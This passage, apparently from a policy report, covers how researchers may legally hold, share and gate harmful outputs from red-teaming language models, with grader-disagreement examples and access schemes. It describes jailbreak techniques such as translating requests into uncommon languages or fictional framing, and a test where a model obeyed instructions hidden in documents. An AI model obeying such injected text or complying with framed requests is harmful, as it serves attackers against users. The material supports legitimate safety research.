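Suppose the red team finds two images among its 10,000 outputs that seem to meet the federal definition. Section 2252A has a narrow defence to a possession charge for people who had fewer than three images. They must have acted promptly and in good faith either to take reasonable steps to destroy each image, or to report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give it access to each image. They must also not have kept any image or let anyone except such an agency see one. Section 1466A has a matching defence.

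If the team had found five images, it couldn't use the defence, even if it deleted them within the hour. The defence would also fail if the team had found only two images but a tester had emailed one to a colleague for a second opinion. The offences require knowledge, so the team commits no crime by holding an image that nobody has noticed. Prosecutors might well decline to charge researchers who promptly reported five images, but that would be at the prosecutors' discretion. The defence also gives researchers time only to dispose of an image, so they can't use the image to check a grader or build a test set.

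The rules for providers are clearer. Under *Reporting requirements of providers* (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), a provider that learns of an apparent CSAM offence must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. It may choose whether to include the image. A provider doesn't have to search for such material, but it can be fined for knowingly and wilfully failing to report what it finds. The maximum fine for a first failure is $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For later failures, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

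After reporting, the provider must preserve the contents of the report for one year, along with any accessible files that give context. It must keep them in a secure location and limit staff access. It must also follow the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government guide to managing security risks. The framework describes results to achieve, such as controlling access to sensitive data, and organisations choose much of the method themselves.

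A provider may keep the material for more than a year only to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation or to prevent it. The statute permits longer preservation but doesn't mention training, though a company could argue that training a better detection classifier serves this purpose. Kale and colleagues describe training on CSAM as something only law enforcement may do. A provider also can't pass the images to outside researchers, because Section 2258A allows it to disclose the images in a report only to law enforcement, to NCMEC or in response to legal process.

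The neighbouring section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from a provider's reporting or preservation duties. A provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct or acts maliciously, recklessly or for a purpose unrelated to those duties.

An AI developer that runs a public chatbot or image generator is probably a provider, because the term includes companies that offer remote computing to the public. But Congress wrote these rules with users' uploads in mind. If the developer's own red team generated the image, the developer can report and preserve it, but the protection doesn't clearly cover generating it.

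Developers also have good reason to report doubtful cases. The reporting duty covers apparent violations of section 2252A but not of section 1466A, so a provider doesn't have to report an obscene cartoon. But platforms tend to report anything that resembles CSAM, as Pfefferkorn explains. They risk a fine if they fail to report an image of a real child, and almost nothing if they report a synthetic one. NCMEC and the police must then work out whether a real child needs help.

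A university team has neither a provider's duty to report nor its legal protection. Even if the university counts as a provider because it runs an email service, images that a laboratory generates in an experiment are unrelated to that service. The team can still report the images to the police or the CyberTipline, but it has no right to preserve them for a year and no immunity if it does.

### Contractors that store abuse images

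Congress has had to explicitly protect even people whose reasons for handling CSAM are hard to question. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act, protects people who send NCMEC an image of their own abuse as children. It also protects companies that store images for NCMEC under contract, and it extended the preservation period from 90 days to one year.

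The Safe Cloud Storage Act gives similar protection to cloud companies that store evidence for police and prosecutors. Senator Blackburn's office argued in *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate* that these companies needed the protection NCMEC's contractors already had. The President signed the bill on 2 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026).

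The new law is the House bill, H.R. 7834, whose Senate companion was S. 3023. For police contractors, the table uses the text that senators took up on 20 May, as given in the U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2026), so the enacted wording may differ in places.

| | Provider after a report | NCMEC's contractor | Police contractor (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | CyberTipline report | Contract with NCMEC and designation by it | Contract with a federal, state or local agency |
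| Security standard | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | NIST Cybersecurity Framework |
| Staff access | Only as needed for preservation | As few employees as possible | As few as possible, with a list of those who had access, and only with the agency's consent |
| End-to-end encryption or equivalent | Not specified | Required | Required |
| Independent annual audit | Not specified | Required | Required, including against NIST's detailed list of controls |
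| Storage in the United States | Not specified | Not specified | Required, unless the agency approves a transfer for an investigation |
| Does negligence remove protection? | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the Senate text, a police contractor must also notify the Justice Department within 30 days of signing a contract. If the agency stops paying, the contractor must keep preserving the evidence until another agency can lawfully take it over.

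The text calls such a company an "approved vendor", but Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) points out that H.R. 7834 doesn't require any authority to certify it. The company needs a contract and a notification letter. This is a weakness, though a smaller one than the headline suggests, because the Senate text's definition of an approved vendor includes complying with the security rules. A company that ignored them would lose its protection from lawsuits and prosecution, but only after someone discovered the failure, perhaps because images had already leaked.

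According to Bureaucracy Times, H.R. 7834 covers child pornography, obscene images of minors (including drawings) and intimate images of identifiable minors, including AI-generated ones. A company can therefore store nearly every kind of image discussed so far if a police force hires it to do so. A university could meet every technical condition in the table and still have no legal protection, because US law grants authority by role. Defenders of the strict position can reply that a contract at least makes clear who is answerable for the images, and to whom, but this reply is weaker when nobody inspects the contractor beforehand.

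### Britain, Germany and the European Union

In England and Wales, section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it a crime to possess an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, so a realistic generated image counts even if the child doesn't exist. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also covers some pornographic drawings and other unrealistic images of children. Most of the questions that divide American courts therefore don't arise in English law.

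It is more open to research in one respect, because section 160 provides a defence for anyone with a "legitimate reason" for possessing the image and sets no limit on the number of images. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which involved a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that academic research could be a legitimate reason. It told courts to be sceptical of the claim and consider whether the defendant was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding the material. A team that could have used hashes or harmless substitutes would struggle to meet that standard.

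Generating an image raises a separate problem, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to "make" an indecent image of a child. Courts have ruled that deliberately downloading one counts as making it. The "legitimate reason" defence doesn't cover making. Another defence does, but it mainly protects people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The new testing powers that UK AISI describes are an attempt to fill this gap.

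German law also covers realistic images of children who don't exist. Section 184b of the criminal code makes it a crime to possess child pornographic content that shows a real or realistic event, and bans distributing even clearly fictional content. The section exempts acts that serve only to fulfil official tasks, tasks agreed with a public authority, or official or professional duties. A police laboratory clearly qualifies. It is much less certain whether an academic's own project is a "professional duty", though a university could strengthen its case through an agreement with the authorities.

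In 2021, Germany's parliament set a minimum sentence of one year for possession, which prevented prosecutors from dropping minor cases, even those against parents and teachers who had saved or forwarded an image to warn others. Parliament lowered the minimum to three months in 2024. These people had not asked for a research exemption, but their cases weaken the argument that prosecutors' discretion will always protect people who act in good faith.

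EU Directive 2011/93 underlies these national laws and requires member states to criminalise the possession of CSAM, including "realistic images" of a child. The offence applies only to people who act "without right", which, according to the directive's preamble, allows states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. States may also exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps purely for private use, provided that the person used no real abuse material to make them and there is no risk of the images spreading. Each country decides whether to create a research defence, so a consortium with teams in three countries can't assume that an archive lawful in one is lawful in the others.

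### Terrorist material

Laws on terrorist material mostly concern what a reader might do with it and whether someone wants to encourage violence. This gives research a stronger claim, because a researcher's purpose bears directly on the danger.

Britain has one of the broadest possession offences. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers anyone who collects, records or possesses information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or who views it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to show a terrorist purpose, but the House of Lords held in 2009 that the information must be of a kind that would give practical help. A model's step-by-step plan for an attack would fall within the offence, but the recruitment leaflet among the red team's outputs probably would not.

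A person with a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty, and since 2019 the statute has expressly listed academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A university team with a written protocol and ethics approval would have a strong case. A company's red team is less certain to count as "academic", but the list isn't exhaustive, so safety testing might still qualify.

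Sharing falls under the Terrorism Act 2006, which makes it a crime to distribute a terrorist publication while intending to encourage or assist terrorism, or being reckless about whether it will. It would be hard to argue that sending the leaflet to another research group under agreed conditions meets that description. Posting it without context would be riskier.

EU Regulation 2021/784 covers the public dissemination of terrorist content. A hosting service must remove such content within one hour of a national authority's order, then preserve it for six months so that courts can review the order and investigators can use the material. Content disseminated for research, education or journalism doesn't count as terrorist content, but authorities must assess whether that is the true purpose.

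Under the regulation's preamble, material behind a registration page is still public if the site admits applicants automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. A gated dataset on Hugging Face's default setting would therefore be public, while one whose owner reviews each request would not.

New Zealand has gone further in requiring permission for research. In 2019 its censor banned the Christchurch attacker's video and manifesto, which made it a crime to possess either, and invited researchers and journalists to apply for exemptions. Defenders of the strict position want something close to this, a default ban with a public official who can authorise particular people. In the United States, people may generally possess terrorist propaganda, though they may not give material support to a designated group.

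### Information about weapons

Section 842(p) of Title 18 is the main US statute on weapons instructions. It covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. It prohibits teaching or distributing the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or giving it to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it that way. It doesn't prohibit possessing the information.

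The red team could therefore keep a model's detailed answer about a weapon and send it to another laboratory without breaking this law. It could probably even publish the answer knowing that some reader might misuse it, because the law applies only to someone who intends a crime or knows that a recipient plans one. However, export controls can restrict what a team sends to foreign colleagues, and special rules protect classified information and some information about nuclear weapons.

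English law is stricter, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies equally to a terrorist group's manual and a model's answer. A British researcher who saves an answer that would be practically useful to a terrorist needs a reasonable excuse, while an American researcher doesn't. Possessing cyberattack code is not in itself an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers people who supply hacking tools that they believe are likely to be used in a crime, or who obtain them for criminal use.

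United States law permits nearly everyone to hold weapons information, so a rule against holding anything without legal authority has little effect on it there.

### The law by class of material

The table gives the usual position for a research team with no special authority. The last row covers insults, threats and other distressing text that falls outside the other classes.

| Class of material | Possession | Sharing | Duty to report |
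|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM that shows a real child or a real child's likeness | A crime in the US, UK and EU. The US has a defence for fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported. England and Wales have a "legitimate reason" defence. | A crime, apart from reports to police or authorised bodies | US providers must report to NCMEC. Researchers have no general federal duty, but some states impose one. |
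| CSAM that shows no real child | In the US, the Seventh Circuit protects obscene images kept at home, but not at work. Realistic images are a crime in England and Wales and in Germany. | A crime in the US if obscene, and in England and Wales and in Germany if realistic | US providers must report an image that appears to show a real child. |
| Terrorist material | Generally lawful in the US. A crime in the UK if practically useful to a terrorist, with an excuse for academic research. | A crime in the UK if the sharer intends to encourage or assist terrorism or is reckless about it. EU hosts must remove public content when ordered, but research is exempt. | EU hosts must report content that involves an imminent threat to life. People in the UK must report information that could help prevent an attack. |
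| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Generally lawful in the US. In the UK, weapons instructions fall under the terrorism offence. | A crime in the US if the sharer intends a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans one. Export and secrecy laws may also apply. | No general duty |
| Lawful but abusive or distressing text | Generally lawful | Generally lawful for research, within the limits of laws on threats, harassment and hate speech | No general duty |

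## Publishing harmful outputs openly: the case from reproducibility

US law allows research teams to publish much of the harmful text they get models to produce, and some researchers think teams usually should. Their main argument is that safety results depend on labels, and nobody outside the team can check a label without reading the answer it describes.

### Two graders, the same 100 answers

Suppose the red team runs two graders on the same 100 answers to jailbreak prompts. Grader A marks 20 answers as successful attacks, so the team would report an attack success rate of 20%. Grader B marks 8, for a rate of 8%. The graders agree on 84 answers, but both marked 78 of those as harmless, and most of the 78 are plain refusals.

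The table's second column lists everything a reader can learn from the labels. The last two columns show two different results a careful person might reach after reading the answers.

| Verdict | Answers | Truly harmful, case 1 | Truly harmful, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders mark a success | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A marks a success | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Only B marks a success | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither marks a success | 78 | 1 | 0 |
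| Total | 100 | 20 | 9 |

In case 1, A makes 4 mistakes and B makes 14, mostly by missing harmful answers. A's rate of 20% is correct only because its two misses and two false alarms cancel out. In case 2, A makes 15 mistakes, mostly false alarms, and B makes 1. The labels are identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which grader to trust. Someone has to read the answers, starting with the 16 on which the graders disagree.

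Real graders' results can differ much more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. For one of the attacked models, the keyword check counted the attack as successful on all 50 requests. The researchers read the 50 final responses and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

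Graders can also make an unsafe model look safe. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models grade the same 900 responses with the same instructions. The share they labelled as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 responses, a small grader, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none as compliant, while the reference grader labelled 128 as compliant. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the responses, only slightly more than the roughly 72% agreement that a program would have reached by labelling everything a refusal.

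The grading instructions probably contributed to these misses, because under them an answer counted as "evasive" if it gave fiction or a general overview without harmful detail. Several of the attacks were requests for the harmful content as a story or a historical account, and the small graders seem to have judged the style instead of the substance. In the first set, the reference grader found 26 compliant answers to prompts with a fictional frame, and two of the small graders marked none of them as compliant.

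Even the reference grader may have undercounted compliance. Human annotators read a sample from the first set, and their labels imply a compliance rate of 27.1%, compared with 16.5% for the reference grader on the same items. But the annotators agreed with only about half of the grader's "evasive" labels, so part of the disagreement is over what should count as compliance. Readers need the text of the answers to judge this for themselves.

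Bin Safi released the labels, instructions and scripts but restricted access to the responses. Outsiders can therefore recompute every rate, but they can't run a newer grader on the same answers or check the annotators' judgement. The labels are still useful on their own, because a count of zero compliant answers beside 180 evasive ones is a clear warning that anyone can see without reading anything harmful. Publishing labels exposes some of the worst failures, but it can't show which grader is right.

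Outsiders can rerun the published prompts and grade the new answers, but this tests the model rather than the original labels, because models give different answers each time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the stricter model grader found no successful answers when Llama 2 was given 50 plain harmful requests in the baseline test. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, the same grader counted half of the requests as successes. Rerunning prompts also produces more harmful text, and it becomes impossible once a company withdraws the model.

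### What researchers have published

Much of the public material consists of questions for models rather than harmful answers from them. Röttger and colleagues reviewed only text datasets that people could download from GitHub or Hugging Face. Of the 144 datasets they found by December 2024, 88 consist of chat-style questions and instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions, and 9 of text for a model to complete. The largest group by topic is the 53 datasets that each cover several kinds of safety problem, and another 33 test for social bias. Most of the datasets have permissive licences. Röttger and colleagues don't report how many of the datasets include harmful answers, so the total isn't evidence that researchers commonly publish such answers.

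Three well-known releases differ on exactly this point.

| | ClearHarm | WildJailbreak | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | FAR.AI, a research non-profit | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and universities | NVIDIA |
| Size | 179 prompts | About 262,000 prompt–response pairs | 34,248 samples |
| Harmful answers? | No | No, harmful prompts come with refusals | Yes |
| Terms | Public, with no stated terms | Planned: a content warning, a terms agreement and a justification from each user | Public, with a licence that allows commercial use |

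*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is meant to contain only requests that every model should refuse. Many older tests include requests for medical advice or extreme political opinions, which developers may reasonably decide to allow. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write requests about biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code. The test has 179 prompts, which they consider enough to evaluate a model but too few to train one. The only answer included with each prompt is the same stock refusal. Anyone can use ClearHarm to attack a model, but they have to produce and grade the outputs themselves.

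The training set WildJailbreak contains about 133,000 harmful prompts, either direct requests or jailbreaks, according to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced it. The researchers paired these with refusals written by GPT-3.5. The other prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and come with helpful answers. The researchers planned to restrict the data to people who could justify their need for it. Röttger and colleagues still include WildJailbreak in their review, so their definition of "open" covers at least one dataset for which restricted access was planned.

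Aegis 2.0 goes furthest in publishing harmful outputs openly. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompts with answers. Mistral-7B, an early model that complied with many harmful requests, wrote 12,168 of the answers, and another model wrote the other 5,200 as deliberate refusals. The researchers planned to monitor access, but NVIDIA's documentation page *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety NIM* now lists the dataset as public under the name Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2.

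### Safeguards for teams without their own data

Supporters of openness also argue that public data lets small teams build safeguards they couldn't otherwise afford. The WildJailbreak dataset supports this, although it contains no harmful answers. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on a standard public mix of instructions, and another on the same mix with its refusals replaced by WildJailbreak examples. Attacks from HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, succeeded 20.8% of the time against the first copy and 3.1% against the second. A third copy, trained without WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, refused 54.4% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the copy trained on the whole dataset.

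Refusals are therefore enough to teach a model to refuse, but a filter that screens answers also needs examples of harmful answers, and each answer needs its own label. Ghosh and colleagues trained one filter on labels for whole conversations and another with separate labels for answers. In one test on answers, the first had an F1 score of 51.1% and the second 75.3%. A conversation label is wrong for the answer whenever a model refuses a harmful request, because the conversation counts as unsafe even though the answer is safe.

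The best filter trained on Aegis alone averaged 80.8% across four public tests. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which started from the same base model but was trained on unreleased data, averaged 76.4%. WildGuard, an Ai2 filter trained on a much larger dataset, averaged 82.8%, though three of the four tests resembled its training data.

NVIDIA used a training method that small teams could also use, because it adjusts only a small part of an existing model. Labeling the data took far more effort. About twelve annotators made 86,736 annotations over six months. A university group that downloads Aegis doesn't have to repeat that work and can correct the labels. Correction matters because agreement between annotators was only about 74%, and a panel of three language models supplied many of the labels for answers. The dataset's main weakness is that all its harmful answers come from one old model, so a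 filter trained on them may miss the more fluent and detailed answers of current models.

### Comparing results and choosing who does research

The comparison with Llama Guard and WildGuard was possible because others had published their tests. Ai2 released one of them, a set of 5,299 human-annotated items for testing whether tools can recognise harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals (Dziri, 2024, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*).

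Companies often report safety results that nobody else can compare in this way. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 model releases that ranked highly on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for only 16. For 11 of those, they used their own undisclosed data, and for Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 they used nothing else. Readers couldn't tell whether two developers had asked equally hard questions. But publishing more data wouldn't solve this by itself, since the 29 releases together used only 14 open safety datasets.

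Publication can also undermine later comparisons. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that many safety benchmarks have become unreliable because models were trained on them or already score too well to be told apart. Published answers used to test graders have the same weakness. A team can reduce the problem by publishing most of its material and holding back a small part for later tests, but outsiders then have to trust its results on that part.

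The argument about control is more political. A company that holds the only copies of its models' harmful outputs can decide which critics may examine them and on what conditions. Participants in a 2024 meeting organised by Mozilla and Columbia University wanted openness to bring a wider range of people and approaches into AI safety, according to the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). The public datasets give this view some support. Of the 144 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 69 came only from universities and non-profits, and 30 came only from industry. Researchers also build on each other's releases. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 were based partly or wholly on older ones.

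### Limits that supporters of openness accept

The case for openness covers only lawful material. The need to check a grader doesn't entitle anyone to publish CSAM. ClearHarm, WildJailbreak and Aegis contain only text, but distributing sexual text about minors can also break obscenity law. Aegis has a category for such text, and Ghosh and colleagues were collecting more examples for it. A team should take legal advice before publishing outputs in this category.

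Detailed weapons instructions are legal to publish in the United States in most circumstances, but there are good reasons to withhold them. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the information their prompts request inherently harmful and say that public chatbots should not provide it. It would make little sense to then post the same information on a website. Publishing the prompts is easier to defend, because they name a goal without explaining how to reach it.

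Even the WildJailbreak researchers, who call for more openness in safety research, planned to put conditions on access to a dataset that contains no harmful answers. They judged that the benefits of release far outweighed the added risk, but they did not measure this.

It is harder to decide which answers are detailed enough to withhold. Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish requests that are useful only for attacks from dual-use ones. The team could apply this test to its prompts, but a prompt doesn't reliably show how harmful the answer is. An answer that a grader marks as compliant may be vague or wrong, and Bin Safi didn't check whether any of the compliant answers would work. Someone with the relevant expertise would have to read the answers before the team could release the harmless ones.

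Withholding dangerous answers also prevents the public from checking whether a grader catches the attacks that matter most, those that yield usable help with a weapon. A grader that does well on published insults and scams may do badly on chemistry. For weapons answers, the team can still publish the grader's instructions and label counts, but it has to rely on a few trusted experts to read the answers and report how often the grader was wrong.

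## Keeping harmful outputs under controlled access

Under controlled access, a custodian keeps the harmful outputs, qualified people examine them under set conditions, and everyone else sees only the results. An expert who reads dangerous answers in private and reports just how often a grader was wrong is already using a simple form of this.

The main argument for this arrangement is that very few people need to read an answer to establish what it shows. In the example of two graders and 100 answers, one outsider could decide which grader to trust by reading the 16 disputed answers. That reader would side with grader A on 13 of them in the first case, and with grader B on 15 in the second. Larger collections don't require much more reading. If an outsider reads a random 400 of the red team's 10,000 flagged outputs and finds 80 harmless ones, about 20% of the collection is harmless, with a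 margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Most readers of the team's paper need only that figure and a reason to trust the person who produced it.

A custodian also knows who has the material. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, makes this argument about data on dangerous viruses. Pannu said in Axios's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access," but that nobody should post the data where no one can track the downloads. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool after they get it.

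Controlled access has drawbacks that open publication avoids, because someone has to judge applicants and may do so slowly or unfairly. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, support access controls but criticise the committees that screen requests for human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and applicants can rarely appeal. The benefits of controlled access also depend on whether it keeps out the people it should, which is an empirical question.

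### Six ways to grant access

Archives of sensitive research data have long used such restrictions. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* describes seven tiers and argues that a choice between public and restricted data is no longer enough. For harmful outputs, six methods cover most of the range of restrictions, roughly from loosest to strictest.

A site with click-through terms admits anyone who accepts its conditions. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shares a dataset of harmful prompts and responses this way. Visitors must log in and agree to share their contact information. This ensures only that each user has an account and has had a chance to read the conditions. The owner gets a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, though some may have given false names. The same requirements apply to all 57 categories of harm in the dataset, including the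 15 that the researchers package separately as high-risk.

With manual approval, the files stay closed to each applicant until the owner accepts their request. On Hugging Face, the owner sees the applicant's username and email address and can ask about affiliation or purpose. The protection depends on how carefully the owner checks, and approving every plausible request within a minute adds little over a click-through. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions share this work by vetting their own researchers and vouching for them, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. The proposal is for biological AI tools, but a university could also vouch for someone who wants to study jailbreaks. An independent researcher would need another sponsor.

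A signed data-use agreement turns the conditions into a contract, often with the applicant's institution as a party. According to *Restricted data management*, such an agreement can cover all of the "Five Safes", a common framework for access to sensitive data:

- safe data: how the holder has treated the data to reduce risk
- safe people: the users' credentials
- safe projects: the research they propose
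- safe settings: where and how they will handle the data
- safe outputs: what they may publish

The conditions still apply after the recipient has the files. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* lists changes that may require notice or new approval, such as adding a collaborator, changing the research purpose or moving the data to another computer system. A university that breaks an agreement risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, although the agreement can't physically stop anyone from copying a file.

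Each of these three methods gives the user a copy that the owner can't take back. The other three keep the material with the owner.

A query service answers questions about the data without releasing it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes an example from biology, the Secure DNA Project, which compares customers' DNA orders with a database of hazardous sequences. Both stay encrypted during the comparison, so the service doesn't expose the customer's design, and customers can't extract dangerous sequences from the database. A service for the red team's outputs might tell a researcher how many answers in a category both graders marked as harmful. It could serve many people at little risk, but it needs limits. If someone asks how many answers in a group of 50 are harmful, then asks again with one answer removed, they learn that answer's label. The service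 can refuse questions about small or overlapping groups and cap the number of queries. It also shouldn't let users search the text freely, since they could confirm guesses about dangerous details.

Users of a secure room or server run their code where the data is kept. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the server version, which they call a trusted research environment. Approved users run their programs on an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet, and they can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work this way on OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States, though not at the scale needed to train large AI models.

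On such a server, an outsider could run a new grader on all 10,000 outputs and leave with a table of verdicts. Someone would check the table and any log files before they left the server, because a program can print the text it has read. Filters trained on the server are harder to release safely because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous content.

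In the strictest method, the outsider sends a grader or a question to the custodian instead of visiting. The custodian's staff run the test and return only aggregate results, such as the grader missing 31 of 200 harmful answers. Because the outsider never sees the text, they can't notice anything unexpected in it and have to trust that the custodian ran the right test.

### What research teams do now

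Many teams keep their raw outputs private without setting up any of these methods. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested software that wraps safety instructions and filters around a language model. They keep their harmful prompts and raw outputs on the machine that ran the evaluation, outside version control (the system that tracks changes to code), and publish only aggregate results.

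Khan and colleagues found a grading mistake in one of their own experiments by reading the model's outputs. Outsiders who had only the published percentages could not have found it. The experiment measured how often a model obeyed instructions hidden in documents it was asked to summarise. The grader's labels implied that GPT-5.3-Codex obeyed 18% of the time without the software and 10% with it. When the researchers read the summaries labelled as obeying, they found that most of those produced with the software mentioned the hidden text without obeying it. They corrected the grader, and in a later test the model obeyed no hidden instructions with or without the software. They concluded that the earlier difference was largely an artefact of grading.

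Yang and colleagues keep their full harmful answers under controlled access. They recommend that anyone who holds such material use access controls, logs, retention procedures and institutional review. They also want controls on the models trained on harmful answers, since someone with the weights could generate more.

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI models, divides its records into two tiers. Thal (2026), in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, explains that most records describe only the type of flaw, the affected model, the person who found it, and the risk. A small set also contains the prompts that triggered the flaw, the model's responses, versions of the prompt for different industries, and signatures for detecting the attack. 0DIN vets each of these records before releasing it in full, and the set will grow as more pass review.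 However, 0DIN does not vet readers, and the licence allows anyone who obtains the corpus to pass it on. Thal therefore describes selective publication, which suits flaws that defenders need to know about quickly but not answers that someone could still use to cause harm.

Conferences encourage some disclosure of these choices. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. This makes authors think about release before they submit, but it doesn't set a minimum standard, since they could answer "yes" with either a click-through gate or a secure server.

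### The IBBIS arrangement

The most complete working example comes from biology. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software no longer recognised them reliably. The researchers developed patches with four DNA synthesis companies, and *Science* published the study in October 2025.

The team began the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential for two years. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by the company's chief scientific officer, explains that the team borrowed this approach from cybersecurity, where researchers often keep a newly found flaw secret until a fix is in place. The team delayed publication until screening companies had widely adopted the patches.

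Even then, the methods and data could have helped someone look for remaining gaps. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, and others wanted restraint. The researchers published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit launched in 2024 that also provides free software for screening DNA orders. The arrangement has five parts:

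1. IBBIS keeps the data and code in several tiers, which range from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software.
2. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert biosecurity committee decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
3. Approved users sign an agreement tailored to their request, with non-disclosure terms, before they receive anything.
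4. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. If it can no longer run the programme, another trusted organisation will take over.
5. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and distribution in perpetuity.

*Science* accepted these terms, and Microsoft knows of no leading journal that had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information before.

The endowment and the succession plan solve a common problem with controlled archives. A postdoctoral researcher who promises to provide data on request may change jobs, and the data then becomes either inaccessible or unprotected. Because a committee decides on access, applicants also don't need permission from the researchers whose work they may want to criticise. But this account comes from Microsoft, which designed and paid for the scheme, and it gives no figures on how many people have applied, how many the committee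 refused, or how long decisions take. Those figures would show whether the scheme allows the replication that Microsoft says it does.

Microsoft presents the arrangement as a model for other fields, but it would need two changes to suit a red team's outputs. First, the non-disclosure terms should let users publish error rates and criticism without the original team's permission, because users are admitted to check the team's claims. Second, the declassification rules should allow for material that may never qualify for release. A custodian can release a jailbreak prompt later, since it usually becomes less dangerous once developers have fixed the flaw it exploits, but a correct and detailed answer about a weapon stays useful to an attacker even after the model that wrote it is gone.

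### Matching the controls to the hazard

The IBBIS tiers belong to one study, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues propose common tiers for a whole field, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL). The level depends on how much a type of pathogen data would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data belongs at level 0, and level 4 covers data on virus variants more dangerous than those known in nature. Each level from 2 upwards adds to the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main controls they suggest.

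| Level | Access control | Main technical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on download speed, risk scores |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment, decoy records that reveal intruders, checks on typing patterns |
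| BDL-4 | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, recorded provenance |

Several of these measures are not ready for use. Checks on typing patterns need months of observation for each user. Watermarks, hidden marks that trace a leaked copy to its source, are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. They would be particularly awkward for model outputs, because changing the wording to mark a copy could also change how a grader judges the output.

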